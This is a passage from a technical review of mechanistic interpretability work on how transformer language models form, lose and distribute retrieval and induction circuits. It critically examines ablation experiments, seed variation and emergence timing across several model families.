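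The starting strengths determined which circuit won, sometimes apparently through their effect on a competing circuit. A large *β*″ favoured the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which it belongs to. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both a large *β* and a large *β*″, although *β*″ is not part of it. Musat and colleagues explain this by competition. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 help each other because they share its previous-token head, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs those layers for other jobs. A large *β*″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and gives the one in layers 1 and 2 a chance to form. The full training curves they plot for 12 seeds appear to fit this explanation.

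All these models use induction, so they share an algorithm even when they use different layers. In ordinary training, many more weights could influence the outcome. The experiment also does not explain Xu's seed 42, because none of the three circuits uses direct retrieval.

The layer in which a head forms also varies between runs of models trained on ordinary text. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared nine runs of Pythia-14M. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, for example from "lamb" to "marinated". In every run, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. This is evidence that heads in different layers can play a similar role, though the task is not retrieval. The comparison across runs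 covers attention and performance but not ablations, so it does not establish whether the runs learned the same algorithm.

### Runs that differ in what they can do

Training runs can also differ in how well they retrieve. In *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding*, Bae (2026) trained six standard transformers with about 160 million parameters on web text, changing only the seed. Each test prompt contained a sentence giving a one-word "secret pass-key" within 512 tokens of filler, and ended by asking for the word. The six models scored 14%, 84%, 39%, 98%, 62% and 82%. Each score comes from 160 prompts, so if the prompts are independent, the standard error is at most about 4 points, which is too small to explain the spread.

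The models' ability to predict ordinary text did not show how well they would find passkeys. The usual measure of this ability is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. The six models had an average perplexity of 29.72, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The model that found only 14% of the passkeys had a perplexity of 29.59, slightly better than average.

Bae greatly reduced the spread by changing how a quarter of the heads encode position. Six models with this change scored between 86% and 99%. Size alone did not remove the spread, since four standard models with about 410 million parameters ranged from 19% to 54% on prompts of 2,048 tokens. Each prompt contains only one passkey, so these results measure how well a model finds a conspicuous fact, not how well it matches a key. When Bae used several named passkeys or lists of pairs, the 160-million-parameter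 models scored so low that their spread is hard to interpret.

Bae did not trace the circuit in each run, so a low score could mean that a model has no retrieval circuit or only a weak one. Removing three of the twelve heads in every layer, as a control for general damage, lowered accuracy in the modified models from 90% to 7%. This drop is too large for the control to show whether other heads are specific to retrieval.

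Runs also differ in their predictions on ordinary text. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared five seeds at each size of Pythia model from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seeds' predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models learned how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though every model kept improving. After that, predictions slowly became more alike again across seeds of the larger models, but not across seeds of the smallest. Some abilities develop more consistently across runs. In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar report three that rose and then collapsed in all five runs of a small story model.

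### What a claim about "the" retrieval circuit needs

The number of runs a claim needs depends on how rare an exception it should rule out. If a fraction *f* of runs learn a different circuit, a study of *n* runs misses it with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

One of Xu's six runs had its important heads in the first layer. If the true rate is one in six, a researcher who trained three models would have a 58% chance of missing this kind of circuit, and would need to train 17 to bring that risk below 5%. If all six runs had learned the same circuit, the 95% confidence limit would still allow for exceptions in up to 39% of runs.

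Each run also needs its own controls. Researchers should first repeat the search on one model to see how much the result varies with the same seed. In every run, they should then ablate the heads found in that run, the heads found in other runs, and several random sets from the same layers as each of these groups. The missing first-layer control for seed 271 shows why the random sets have to match both groups. The runs should also have similar accuracy, because otherwise their circuits could differ just because one model has made more progress in training.

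These controls can show that several runs have heads with the same role. To support a claim about the algorithm, researchers also need prompts with more than one possible answer, and interchange interventions in every run to show where the model links key and value. From a single run, a researcher can describe a circuit that this kind of model can learn, but can't tell how often it learns that circuit.

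## When retrieval appears in training and whether it lasts

A circuit in a finished model may have formed early and stayed, or it may have replaced an earlier one. To find out which, researchers repeat the same tests on a series of checkpoints.

### Dating the appearance of an ability

The *emergence time* of an ability is the first checkpoint at which some measure of it reaches a chosen threshold. If *m*(*t*) is the measure at checkpoint *t* and τ is the threshold, then

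emergence time = min { *t* : *m*(*t*) ≥ τ }

When a measure is first seen above a threshold at one checkpoint, it crossed the threshold somewhere between that checkpoint and the one before, so widely spaced checkpoints show only roughly when this happened. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token (*attention sinks*) rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the checkpoints are 70,000 training steps apart, so the rise could have been gradual.

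The choice of measure can also make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an induction head's match score starts at 0 and grows by 2 at every checkpoint. In a list with 65 positions, its attention to the matching position over the first five checkpoints is 2%, 10%, 46%, 86% and 98%. Most of the increase comes between the second and fourth checkpoints.

Jumps can also occur without a softmax. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer with linear attention to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the model was making progress, because the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it.

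A smooth accuracy curve can also hide abrupt changes inside the model. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, trained two-layer models to work out from examples which of three labelling rules applied. Accuracy first levelled off at 30–40%, then at about 75%, and finally reached 100%. In models with several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. The researchers marked a new phase wherever accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps. An even rise from 40% to 75% over 2,000 steps would not count, because it gains only 1.75 points per 100 steps.

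Two measures can give very different dates for the same head. In Pythia 1B, the effective rank of the strongest induction head rose from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion training tokens, but its selectivity for the induction target did not pass 50 until 6.3 billion. (In one of the word-pair models, similarly, the routing score crossed its threshold 110 epochs after accuracy did.)

An emergence time marks only the first crossing, and accuracy can change afterwards. *Detection Without Suppression* describes 15 training runs in which accuracy on the two-name task fell below chance before recovering. During this dip, a linear probe on Pythia-160M detected with 99% accuracy whether a name was a repeat, but the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. The probe already scored about 89% on the untrained model. Replacing the repeated name's activation with one from a prompt without a repeat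 reduced the model's preference for the wrong name during the dip, but harmed its performance after the recovery. The model seems to have used the repetition to favour the repeated name at first, and later learned to reject that name.

### The induction phase change

Much of the interest in sudden emergence goes back to 2022, when Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads appear in a short period early in training. In the same period, the loss curve has a bump and models suddenly get better at using their context. They called this a phase change.

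Later work suggests that different uses of context can develop at different times. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a model that gradually learned to predict a number sequence from its context, then later and suddenly learned associative recall. The blog post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* examines Pythia models trained from ten random seeds. It reports that abilities such as copying appear abruptly, and that chance strongly affects whether they appear at a given model size.

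Xu reports that induction heads and attention sinks form at different times in training. OLMo 1B had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads were attention sinks only by 264 billion, about 11 times later. Each threshold could have been crossed at any point since the previous checkpoint, at 10 and 117 billion tokens respectively, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26. Even a ratio of 5 supports treating them as separate events. This doesn't contradict the phase change described by Olsson and colleagues, which concerned induction.

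### A code-word model that stops generalising

Xu's code-word models were trained to reduce two losses at once, one for stories and one for code words. Xu followed two runs for 10,000 steps and tested them on the harder, out-of-distribution prompts. Accuracy swung between 40% and 78% with seed 42, and between 20% and 67% with seed 271. The swings shrank after about step 7,000, and accuracy settled below 20%. Story loss fell throughout, from about 10 to about 1.2.

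Xu interprets this as competition between the two losses, with the story loss eventually dominating. At step 4,000, Xu doubled the weight on the code-word loss to increase its influence. Accuracy still declined in the end. It is unclear whether the change slowed the decline or contributed to it, because there is no 10,000-step run at the original weight for comparison and the learning rate was also falling at the time.

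Competition may not be the right explanation. In Xu's May paper, the seed 42 model answers 99.5% of ordinary code-word prompts correctly at step 10,000. If both papers describe the same run, the model could still retrieve code words under its training conditions and had lost only the ability to do so under harder ones. Neither training loss rewards that ability, so the model may have settled on a lookup that works for gaps of 5 to 30 tokens and fails for longer ones.

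The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, also affected how well the models generalised. Xu used AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients:

*v*<sub>t</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>)*g*<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup>

Here *g*<sub>t</sub> is the current gradient, and β<sub>2</sub> determines how far back the average reaches, roughly 1/(1 − β<sub>2</sub>) steps. Xu trained models for 4,000 steps at five settings:

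| β<sub>2</sub> | Approximate memory in steps | Best out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 95.1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 93.9% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 81.4% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 68.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% |

The last row is weak evidence about retrieval, because without the average the weights moved more than a thousand times as far as in the other runs, and training probably failed altogether. The other four rows fall in a consistent order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. The table gives only the best accuracy each model reached, so it does not show whether a longer memory makes the ability last. The accuracies are also hard to compare with Xu's other results, because at the usual setting of 0.95 the best accuracy is 94% here, 78% in the main run with seed 42, and 43% in a comparison of optimisers.

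Xu then tried to restore the lost ability by training the final seed-42 model for another 2,000 steps with a fresh optimiser and a higher learning rate. Accuracy started at 16%.

| Starting learning rate | Highest accuracy | Step of the peak | Accuracy at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.5% | 900 | 22.1% |
| 0.0006 | 78.2% | 1,000 | 27.9% |
| 0.0003 | 57.8% | 1,500 | 42.1% |

Xu says this extra training used a doubled code-word weight, but the weight was 4, the same as in the last 6,000 steps of the original run. The recovery must therefore have come from the learning rate or the fresh optimiser.

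Xu concludes that the earlier solution was still accessible to the model. But recovery took about as long as learning from scratch, since seed 42 had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 93.9% at step 800 in the May paper. The model could have relearned the ability with other heads. Ablating the original heads at the new peak would help show whether it did.

### Grammar tests that peak and collapse

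Li and Sreedhar found a more consistent decline in a model with 11.5 million parameters, which they trained from five seeds on text similar to TinyStories. Scores on three of their eight structural tests peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then collapsed in every run.

| Test | Accuracy at its peak | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Modal continuation | 87% | 66% |
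| Adjective order | 89% | 64% |

Judging by their names, these tests concern when a sentence should end, what follows a modal verb such as "can", and the order of adjectives. None appears to require retrieving an item from earlier in the prompt, because a model can learn such patterns in its weights. Most of the lexical and associative tests, which measure learned links between words, emerged at reproducible times and remained stable, so the collapse was not a general failure of the model. But these links can also be stored in the weights, so their stability does not show that retrieval is stable.

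To locate the end-of-sentence collapse, Li and Sreedhar trained two more seeds and swapped residual-stream activations between each run's peak and final checkpoints. Swaps in the first three layers raised accuracy by 38.3 percentage points in seed 17 (*z* = 2.85) and by 23.3 points in seed 99 (*z* = 1.83). If the *z*-scores follow a normal distribution, only seed 17's exceeds the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96.

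Ablation found one critical head in each run, head 0 in one and head 1 in the other, both in the first layer. Head numbers are arbitrary, so this difference doesn't suggest different mechanisms. Ablating some of the heads involved in the collapse had opposite effects on different tests, so those heads had probably acquired other functions rather than simply deteriorated. Li and Sreedhar present this as a hypothesis from one small model.

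### Why in-context learning can fade

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence of fading, in a task that does involve retrieval. Each prompt contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image for the model to label. The images are the keys, the labels are the values, and the ninth image is the query. In training, the prompt always included the query's character, usually in a different drawing. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either look up the label in the prompt or memorise it.

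The test assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random in each prompt, so a model could beat the 50% expected by chance only by using the context. Accuracy rose well above 50% and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall. Singh and colleagues trained most models for 50 million steps, whereas earlier experiments with this setup had stopped after 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

Making the model wider slowed the decline, but making it deeper did not consistently help. A moderate penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as training ran. Applying the penalty only to the MLPs or only to the image encoder also helped, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. The paper suggests that the memorised labels compete with the lookup for space in the model.

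Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the change in a two-layer model without MLPs, using prompts with two character-label pairs. The final model had memorised which label belongs to each character, but it still needed to find that label in the prompt and copy it. When the correct label stood next to the wrong character, the model was still right 98.7% of the time.

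During the lookup phase, the model used induction, and the first layer recorded each character at its label's position. Later, the first-layer heads made each position attend to itself instead, so the records disappeared. The second layer barely changed. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, lookup still rose and fell almost as before. Freezing the first layer at any checkpoint preserved the model's behaviour from that point.

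The two strategies also help each other. A model trained only on prompts that required lookup learned slowly, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a model that had ended up using memorised labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues capture this with a simplified loss:

(*L*<sub>lookup</sub> + μ) × *L*<sub>memory</sub> + competition

The two strategies share some of their parameters, and the last term penalises the model for keeping parameters specific to each strategy. If μ is 0, a perfect lookup reduces the product to 0, and memorising can't reduce it further. If μ is positive, even a perfect lookup leaves some loss, so training keeps improving the memory, and the competition then eliminates the lookup. One reason μ can be positive is that two drawings of a character never match exactly. When the researchers put an exact copy of the query image in the prompt, the lookup lasted.

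This explanation should not apply to ordinary retrieval tests. In the symbol lists, the query is an exact copy of its key, and the pairs change from prompt to prompt, so the model has no fixed answers to memorise. In Xu's tests, too, the model cannot get the code word from its weights, so something else must cause the decline.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes fading to a trade-off between how well a solution predicts and how complex it is. This explanation does not depend on competing circuits, and the paper reports fading even in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads.

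*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) derives fading even in a model that cannot form circuits. Each prompt gives several pairs of an input vector *x*<sub>i</sub> and a number *y*<sub>i</sub> = β · *x*<sub>i</sub> + noise, then asks for the number that goes with a new input. The training data draw β from a limited set of vectors. The best strategy on those data is to average the vectors in that set, weighted by how well each fits the examples, while the best strategy for a new β is to estimate it from the examples alone.

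Their model is kernel regression, which combines fixed features and learns simple polynomials before complicated ones. A rough estimate for a new β needs only products of three inputs:

Σ<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> (*x*<sub>i</sub> · *x*<sub>new</sub>)

The model learns terms of this degree first and can then handle new vectors. With more data, it learns higher-degree terms that pull its answers towards the vectors it was trained on. On this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorised one. The researchers also delayed memorisation in transformers by removing the statistics that the higher-degree terms depend on. The result shows that fading can occur without competing circuits, but because the task is to estimate a number rather than return an item from the prompt, it does not rule out such circuits in the character-labelling models.

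In-context learning can also fade in models trained on text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) reports that *structural* in-context learning, which works even with unfamiliar tokens, appears early in language-model training and quickly disappears.

### Induction heads that come and go

A model can keep an ability while the attention heads that produce it change. Xu identified induction heads at every checkpoint of the three language models, counting any head with an induction selectivity of at least 50. Two thirds of the final induction heads had appeared within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But the first set of heads to qualify overlapped little with the final set, with a Jaccard index of 0.29 to 0.33.

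Both results can be true because they measure different things. Recovery is the share of the final heads that had already appeared. Heads that qualify early and later drop out do not affect recovery, but they lower the Jaccard overlap. In Pythia 1B, for example, Xu's figures fit an early set of five heads and a final set of three, with two in common. Recovery is 2/3, but the two sets contain six distinct heads between them, so the overlap is 2/6. The table gives the counts that best fit Xu's results for all three models.

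| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the first set | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Of these, also in the final set | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads that joined later | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

For the two OLMo models, the figures also come from different checkpoints, because they reached two-thirds recovery only after the first set had formed.

There are so few heads that a change in one can shift the overlap substantially, and each model comes from a single run. The choice of threshold matters less, since the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds between 30 and 100. Some heads also changed far too much for the threshold to explain. For example, the two strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from selectivities of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

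Ablation shows that some of these heads stopped contributing. Removing the three Pythia heads that dropped out lowered accuracy on the random-token induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did not hurt accuracy at the end of training, when all three had become attention sinks.

In OLMoE, however, removing the head whose selectivity had fallen from 156 to 1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This head now attended from the current token to its earlier copy, and Xu regards finding that copy as a step in induction. The two-layer circuit described earlier does not need this step, but a model could find the earlier copy first and then read the token after it. Another OLMoE head had attended to earlier copies throughout training and never qualified as an induction head, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.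 Searching only for the induction pattern would therefore miss heads that contribute to accuracy.

Xu concludes that the ability remains stable while the heads that perform it change, but the ablation results suggest that the ability weakens, at least on this test. Pythia and OLMoE must have scored at least 10% when their circuits formed, because removing the early heads lowered their scores by about 10 points. By the end of training, they scored no more than about 5%. The test uses random tokens, so this decline may be related to the early loss of structural in-context learning.

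## Comparing retrieval circuits across language models

Two training runs of the same model design can produce models that use different attention heads to pass the same test. Models from different developers also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them requires giving them the same task.

### What has to stay the same

A *tokeniser* splits text into tokens, and each family of models has its own. If "Rome" is one token in one model and two in another, the second model has to retrieve two items instead of one. Xu therefore compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B on prompts made only of words that are single tokens in all three. For a test about people and cities, this left 42 names and 30 cities. For longer texts, Bayram (*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, 2026) wrote the prompts without reference to any tokeniser and kept only those whose length suited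 every model.

A comparison also has to report each model's accuracy before anything is removed, because a four-point drop can eliminate one model's ability but only slightly reduce another's. It should report the logit difference too, since the two measures can lead to different conclusions. On the task of choosing between two names, Pythia's top prediction was right on 90.4% of prompts and OLMoE's on only 58.6%, but both models scored the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. OLMoE's accuracy was lower because it more often ranked a function word or punctuation mark first.

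Ablation can produce the opposite mismatch. Removing five heads from OLMoE cut its logit difference on that task from 3.95 to 0.95 but barely changed its accuracy, so anyone measuring only accuracy would have concluded that the heads did nothing.

Xu's May 2026 experiments ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros, while the June experiments replace it with an average, so the effect sizes in the two papers are not directly comparable.

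### Induction in three models

In the May experiments, Xu tested each model on 2,000 random-token sequences (A, B, filler, A). The table shows accuracy before and after removing every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
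| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

All three models answered few questions correctly to begin with, and removing three or four attention heads eliminated nearly all of those correct answers. The number correct fell from 81 to 5 in Pythia, from 20 to 1 in OLMo, and from 96 to 0 in OLMoE. Copying a random earlier token would give about 8 correct answers, so OLMo barely does the task even with all its heads intact.

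The counts are too small for fine comparisons. Xu contrasts OLMo, where two heads seem to account for the whole ability, with Pythia, where six or more heads contribute. But Pythia has 5 correct answers left after losing three heads, 1 after losing six, and none after losing eleven, so the case for a more distributed circuit rests on five answers.

Two other results are better supported. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, removing six heads lowered the score from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads lowered it to 10.6%. Xu also tested OLMoE on web text, at places where the next token had already appeared. There, removing the four induction heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones.

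In the OLMoE control, removing random heads reduced the model's accuracy by almost three quarters. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in the layers in question that contribute to induction. A second experiment is consistent with this explanation. Xu removed all heads with a selectivity of at least 10, so the random sets could not include any of these weaker induction heads, and none of nine such sets brought OLMoE's accuracy below 3.85%. The first control may have happened to include a head that matters. Removing just one OLMoE head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token, lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, nearly as much as the whole control. The four heads are therefore necessary for the behaviour, but probably not the only necessary ones.

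In the second experiment, removing random heads raised Pythia's accuracy to 36%. The controls in the other two models varied less.

| Model | Accuracy before | First random set | Mean of eight others | Range of those eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

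Pythia's usual 4% therefore understates what it can do, since some of its heads must normally suppress induction. Xu removed several likely causes individually, including the attention sinks in those layers, but none of these removals reproduced the effect.

The spread also weakens the evidence for Pythia's induction heads. Removing all eleven candidates leaves 0%, which is about one standard deviation below the random average, and removing one of the random sets did nearly as much damage. The evidence is stronger across the three models together, because in each one removing the candidates did more damage than removing any of the nine random sets. That would happen by chance in all three models about 1 time in 1,000 if the results are independent.

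If these models use the two-step circuit, removing the heads that label each position with the previous token should also stop induction. Xu removed eight or nine such heads per model, and accuracy fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. The control figures are identical to those from the induction-head test, although the two sets of heads differ in number and layer. Xu seems to have reused the figures, so this result lacks a proper control.

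### Heads that look right and do harm

In random-token induction, the model has only one pair to find, but in the name–city test it must choose between two. The test has 500 prompts of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The unfinished sentence is about the first person in half of the prompts and the second person in the other half.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
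|---|---|---|---|
| Right city is the top prediction | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Right city scores above the other city | 73.2% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Logit difference | 0.39 | 1.54 | 1.15 |

Pythia's 49% accuracy understates how often it prefers the right city to the other one. On about 24% of the prompts, it scores the right city above the other but ranks some third token above both. Xu calls the 49% essentially chance because always answering with one of the two cities would score 50%, but Pythia sometimes answers with neither. Similarly, OLMo and OLMoE differ by 12 points in accuracy but are equally good at choosing between the cities.

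To find the responsible heads, Xu looked for those that attend from the final "in" to the correct city, then removed the top five in each model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that attend to the right city | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Induction heads | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
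| Five random heads from the same layers as the first group | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

In Pythia, removing the heads that look right raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. The intact model ranked the correct city above the other city on only 73.2% of prompts, so at least 13 points of the gain must come from better choices between the two. The rest could come from prompts where a third token no longer ranks first.

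Xu's explanation is that four of the five heads are mainly attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token and only incidentally to the city. On this account, what they add to the residual stream competes with the information about the right city. Removing any one of the five heads raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

The attention weights suggest that the five heads may instead lower the score of whatever they attend to, as certain heads in GPT-2 small do with names. The five heads put 30% to 40% of their attention on the right city and 20% to 34% on the wrong one. If they copied what they attend to, they would favour the right city, and removing them would lower the logit difference, but removing them raised it by 1.04. If they lowered the score of what they attend to, they would lower both cities' scores relative to other tokens, and the right city's slightly more, which fits both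 changes. Xu did not look for heads of this kind. Measuring what each head adds directly to the logits of the two cities would distinguish the explanations.

To fix this, Xu left out attention sinks and took the next five heads. This seems to have worked only partly in Pythia. Removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, but removing just one of its heads, which had also been in the first group, raised accuracy by at least 13 points. So the new group also mixes heads that help accuracy with at least one that hurts it.

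The filter failed in the other two models, OLMo and OLMoE. All five of OLMo's original heads are attention sinks, but three of them help with the task. Removing those three one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points. Removing the fourth head made no difference, and removing the fifth raised accuracy. After the filter excluded all five, removing their replacements changed accuracy by only 0.8 points. About 78% of OLMo's heads are attention sinks, compared with 54% in Pythia, so the filter excludes most of its heads. In OLMoE, removing the filtered group raised accuracy by 3 points.

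Xu concludes that researchers should test each head separately, and adds that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. That sum is wrong for both Pythia and the code-word model. In Pythia, the five single gains add up to at least 65 points, but the group gained 37. The code-word model lost a total of about 37 points when four heads were removed one at a time, but 69 when they were removed together. Single ablations can expose a harmful head inside a useful group, but they can miss heads that replace each other.

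### Why previous-token heads matter for cities

A single previous-token label does not distinguish the two cities, but previous-token heads could still link a name to its city in stages. One layer could carry "Anna" to "lives", a later one to "in", and a third to "Paris". The same heads could carry the queried name to the final "in". This is only a guess about OLMo and OLMoE, because Xu did not trace the information with activation swaps.

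The random control in the table matches the five heads chosen for their attention to the city, not the eight or nine previous-token heads. Many of those previous-token heads are in early layers, where removing almost any heads can be destructive. However, removing them raised accuracy on the two-name task by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE, so these models don't need them for everything they do. Each name–city control also comes from a single random draw, whereas Xu used ten draws for much of the work on the other tasks.

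OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward blocks. Xu proposes that such models build many abilities on previous-token heads, because removing these heads did the most damage in OLMoE on three of four tasks. This evidence comes from one model and is clear on only two of the three tasks. On the third, where the model had to give a year later than a stated one, removing the previous-token heads lowered the score by 6.0 points and removing the task's own candidate heads lowered it by 4.6, but removing the candidate heads reduced the logit difference more.

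### Five outcomes of an ablation

To describe such results, Xu sorts each group of heads with a promising attention pattern into one of five categories.

| Category | What happens when the heads are removed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | The largest damage of any group for that model and task, at least three times the damage from random heads | Previous-token heads in OLMoE, name–city test |
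| Secondary cause | Damage of typically 10 points or more and at least three times the random figure, but another group matters more | Heads that attend to the right city in OLMo |
| Correlate | Little or no damage, because the answer is already in the residual stream by that layer | Heads that attend to the right name in Pythia, two-name task |
| Interferer | Accuracy rises, and removing the heads singly also helps | Heads that attend to the right city in Pythia |
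| Null | No clear difference from removing random heads | Heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMoE, two-name task, judged by accuracy |

The categories are useful because attention patterns alone do not distinguish them, but their boundaries are loose. Removing Pythia's correlate heads raised accuracy by 7 points, while removing random heads raised it by an average of 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the correlate heads would also qualify as a null. Xu lists one group as a secondary cause, although removing it did only 1.8 times as much damage as removing random heads. Xu also acknowledges that the interferer category has only one clear example.

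Xu also states that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same primary cause with a similar effect. The name–city test seems to be an exception, since previous-token heads are the primary cause in both OLMo and OLMoE, with effects of 32 and 38 points. The two-name task supports the claim better, since the most damaging heads to remove were previous-token heads in Pythia, heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMo, and heads that attend to the right name in OLMoE.

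### Retrieval heads in long contexts

Researchers who study larger models usually use a *needle-in-a-haystack* test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to define *retrieval heads* in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies. A head counts as copying a token when the model outputs that token while the head's strongest attention is on it in the text. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Removing the top 50 heads brought every model they tested below 50% on the test, while removing 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

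Scores were correlated above 0.8 between a base model and versions trained further from it, but were almost uncorrelated (below 0.1) between model families. Only the first result is informative, because head numbers are not comparable between families.

Bayram's test is very similar to Xu's code-word prompt. Its hidden sentence is "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters, and the prompt ends by asking for the passphrase. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder mixture that includes several keys per text, chains of variables, and questions about real paragraphs.

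| Source | Model | Heads removed | Score before | Score after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram | OLMo-2 7B | 87 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bayram | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

(For Ma and colleagues, the last column is the median of 23 random sets of 16 heads or ten random sets of 64.)

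These conditions suit an ablation much better than a baseline of 4% does. On the harder tasks, though, removing 64 random heads out of 1,024 lowers Llama's score by more than a third. The perfect control results in Bayram's test may partly reflect how easy it is to find a single passphrase.

### Whether retrieval heads are induction heads

Bayram treats induction heads and retrieval heads as distinct, because an induction head continues a repeated pattern while a retrieval head fetches the information needed to answer a question. Ma and colleagues measured the overlap on repeated random sequences, where the 16 retrieval heads in Llama had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. In Qwen2.5, however, the retrieval heads attend to the earlier copy of a word from the question rather than to the token after it. Both patterns involve matching tokens, but the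 Qwen heads would need other heads to retrieve the value.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed induction heads from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts repeat one token many times among random ones, and a model shows *serial recall* if it favours the tokens that followed the earlier repetitions. Removing the strongest induction heads weakened recall more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with 50 or 100 heads removed. The effects were small in absolute terms. The largest was a drop of about 0.0002 from an average probability of roughly 0.0008, in Llama with 100 heads removed.

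Their second experiment is closer to a lookup with keys. The prompt contains five short episodes, each with a different context token, the same middle token and a different target. It ends with one of the context tokens followed by the middle token, so a model that matches only the last token cannot distinguish between the five targets. Removing induction heads often spread the probability over the wrong targets. Removing 50 or 100 random heads sometimes also disturbed the predictions.

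### What the heads match on

Most current models use *rotary position encoding*, which turns each attention query and attention key by an angle that depends on its position. The numbers in these vectors form pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed. For two tokens that are *n* positions apart, pair *i* differs by an angle of

*n* × θ<sup>−2*i*/*d*</sup>

where *d* is the length of the vectors and θ a constant. The first pairs turn quickly and the last ones hardly at all.

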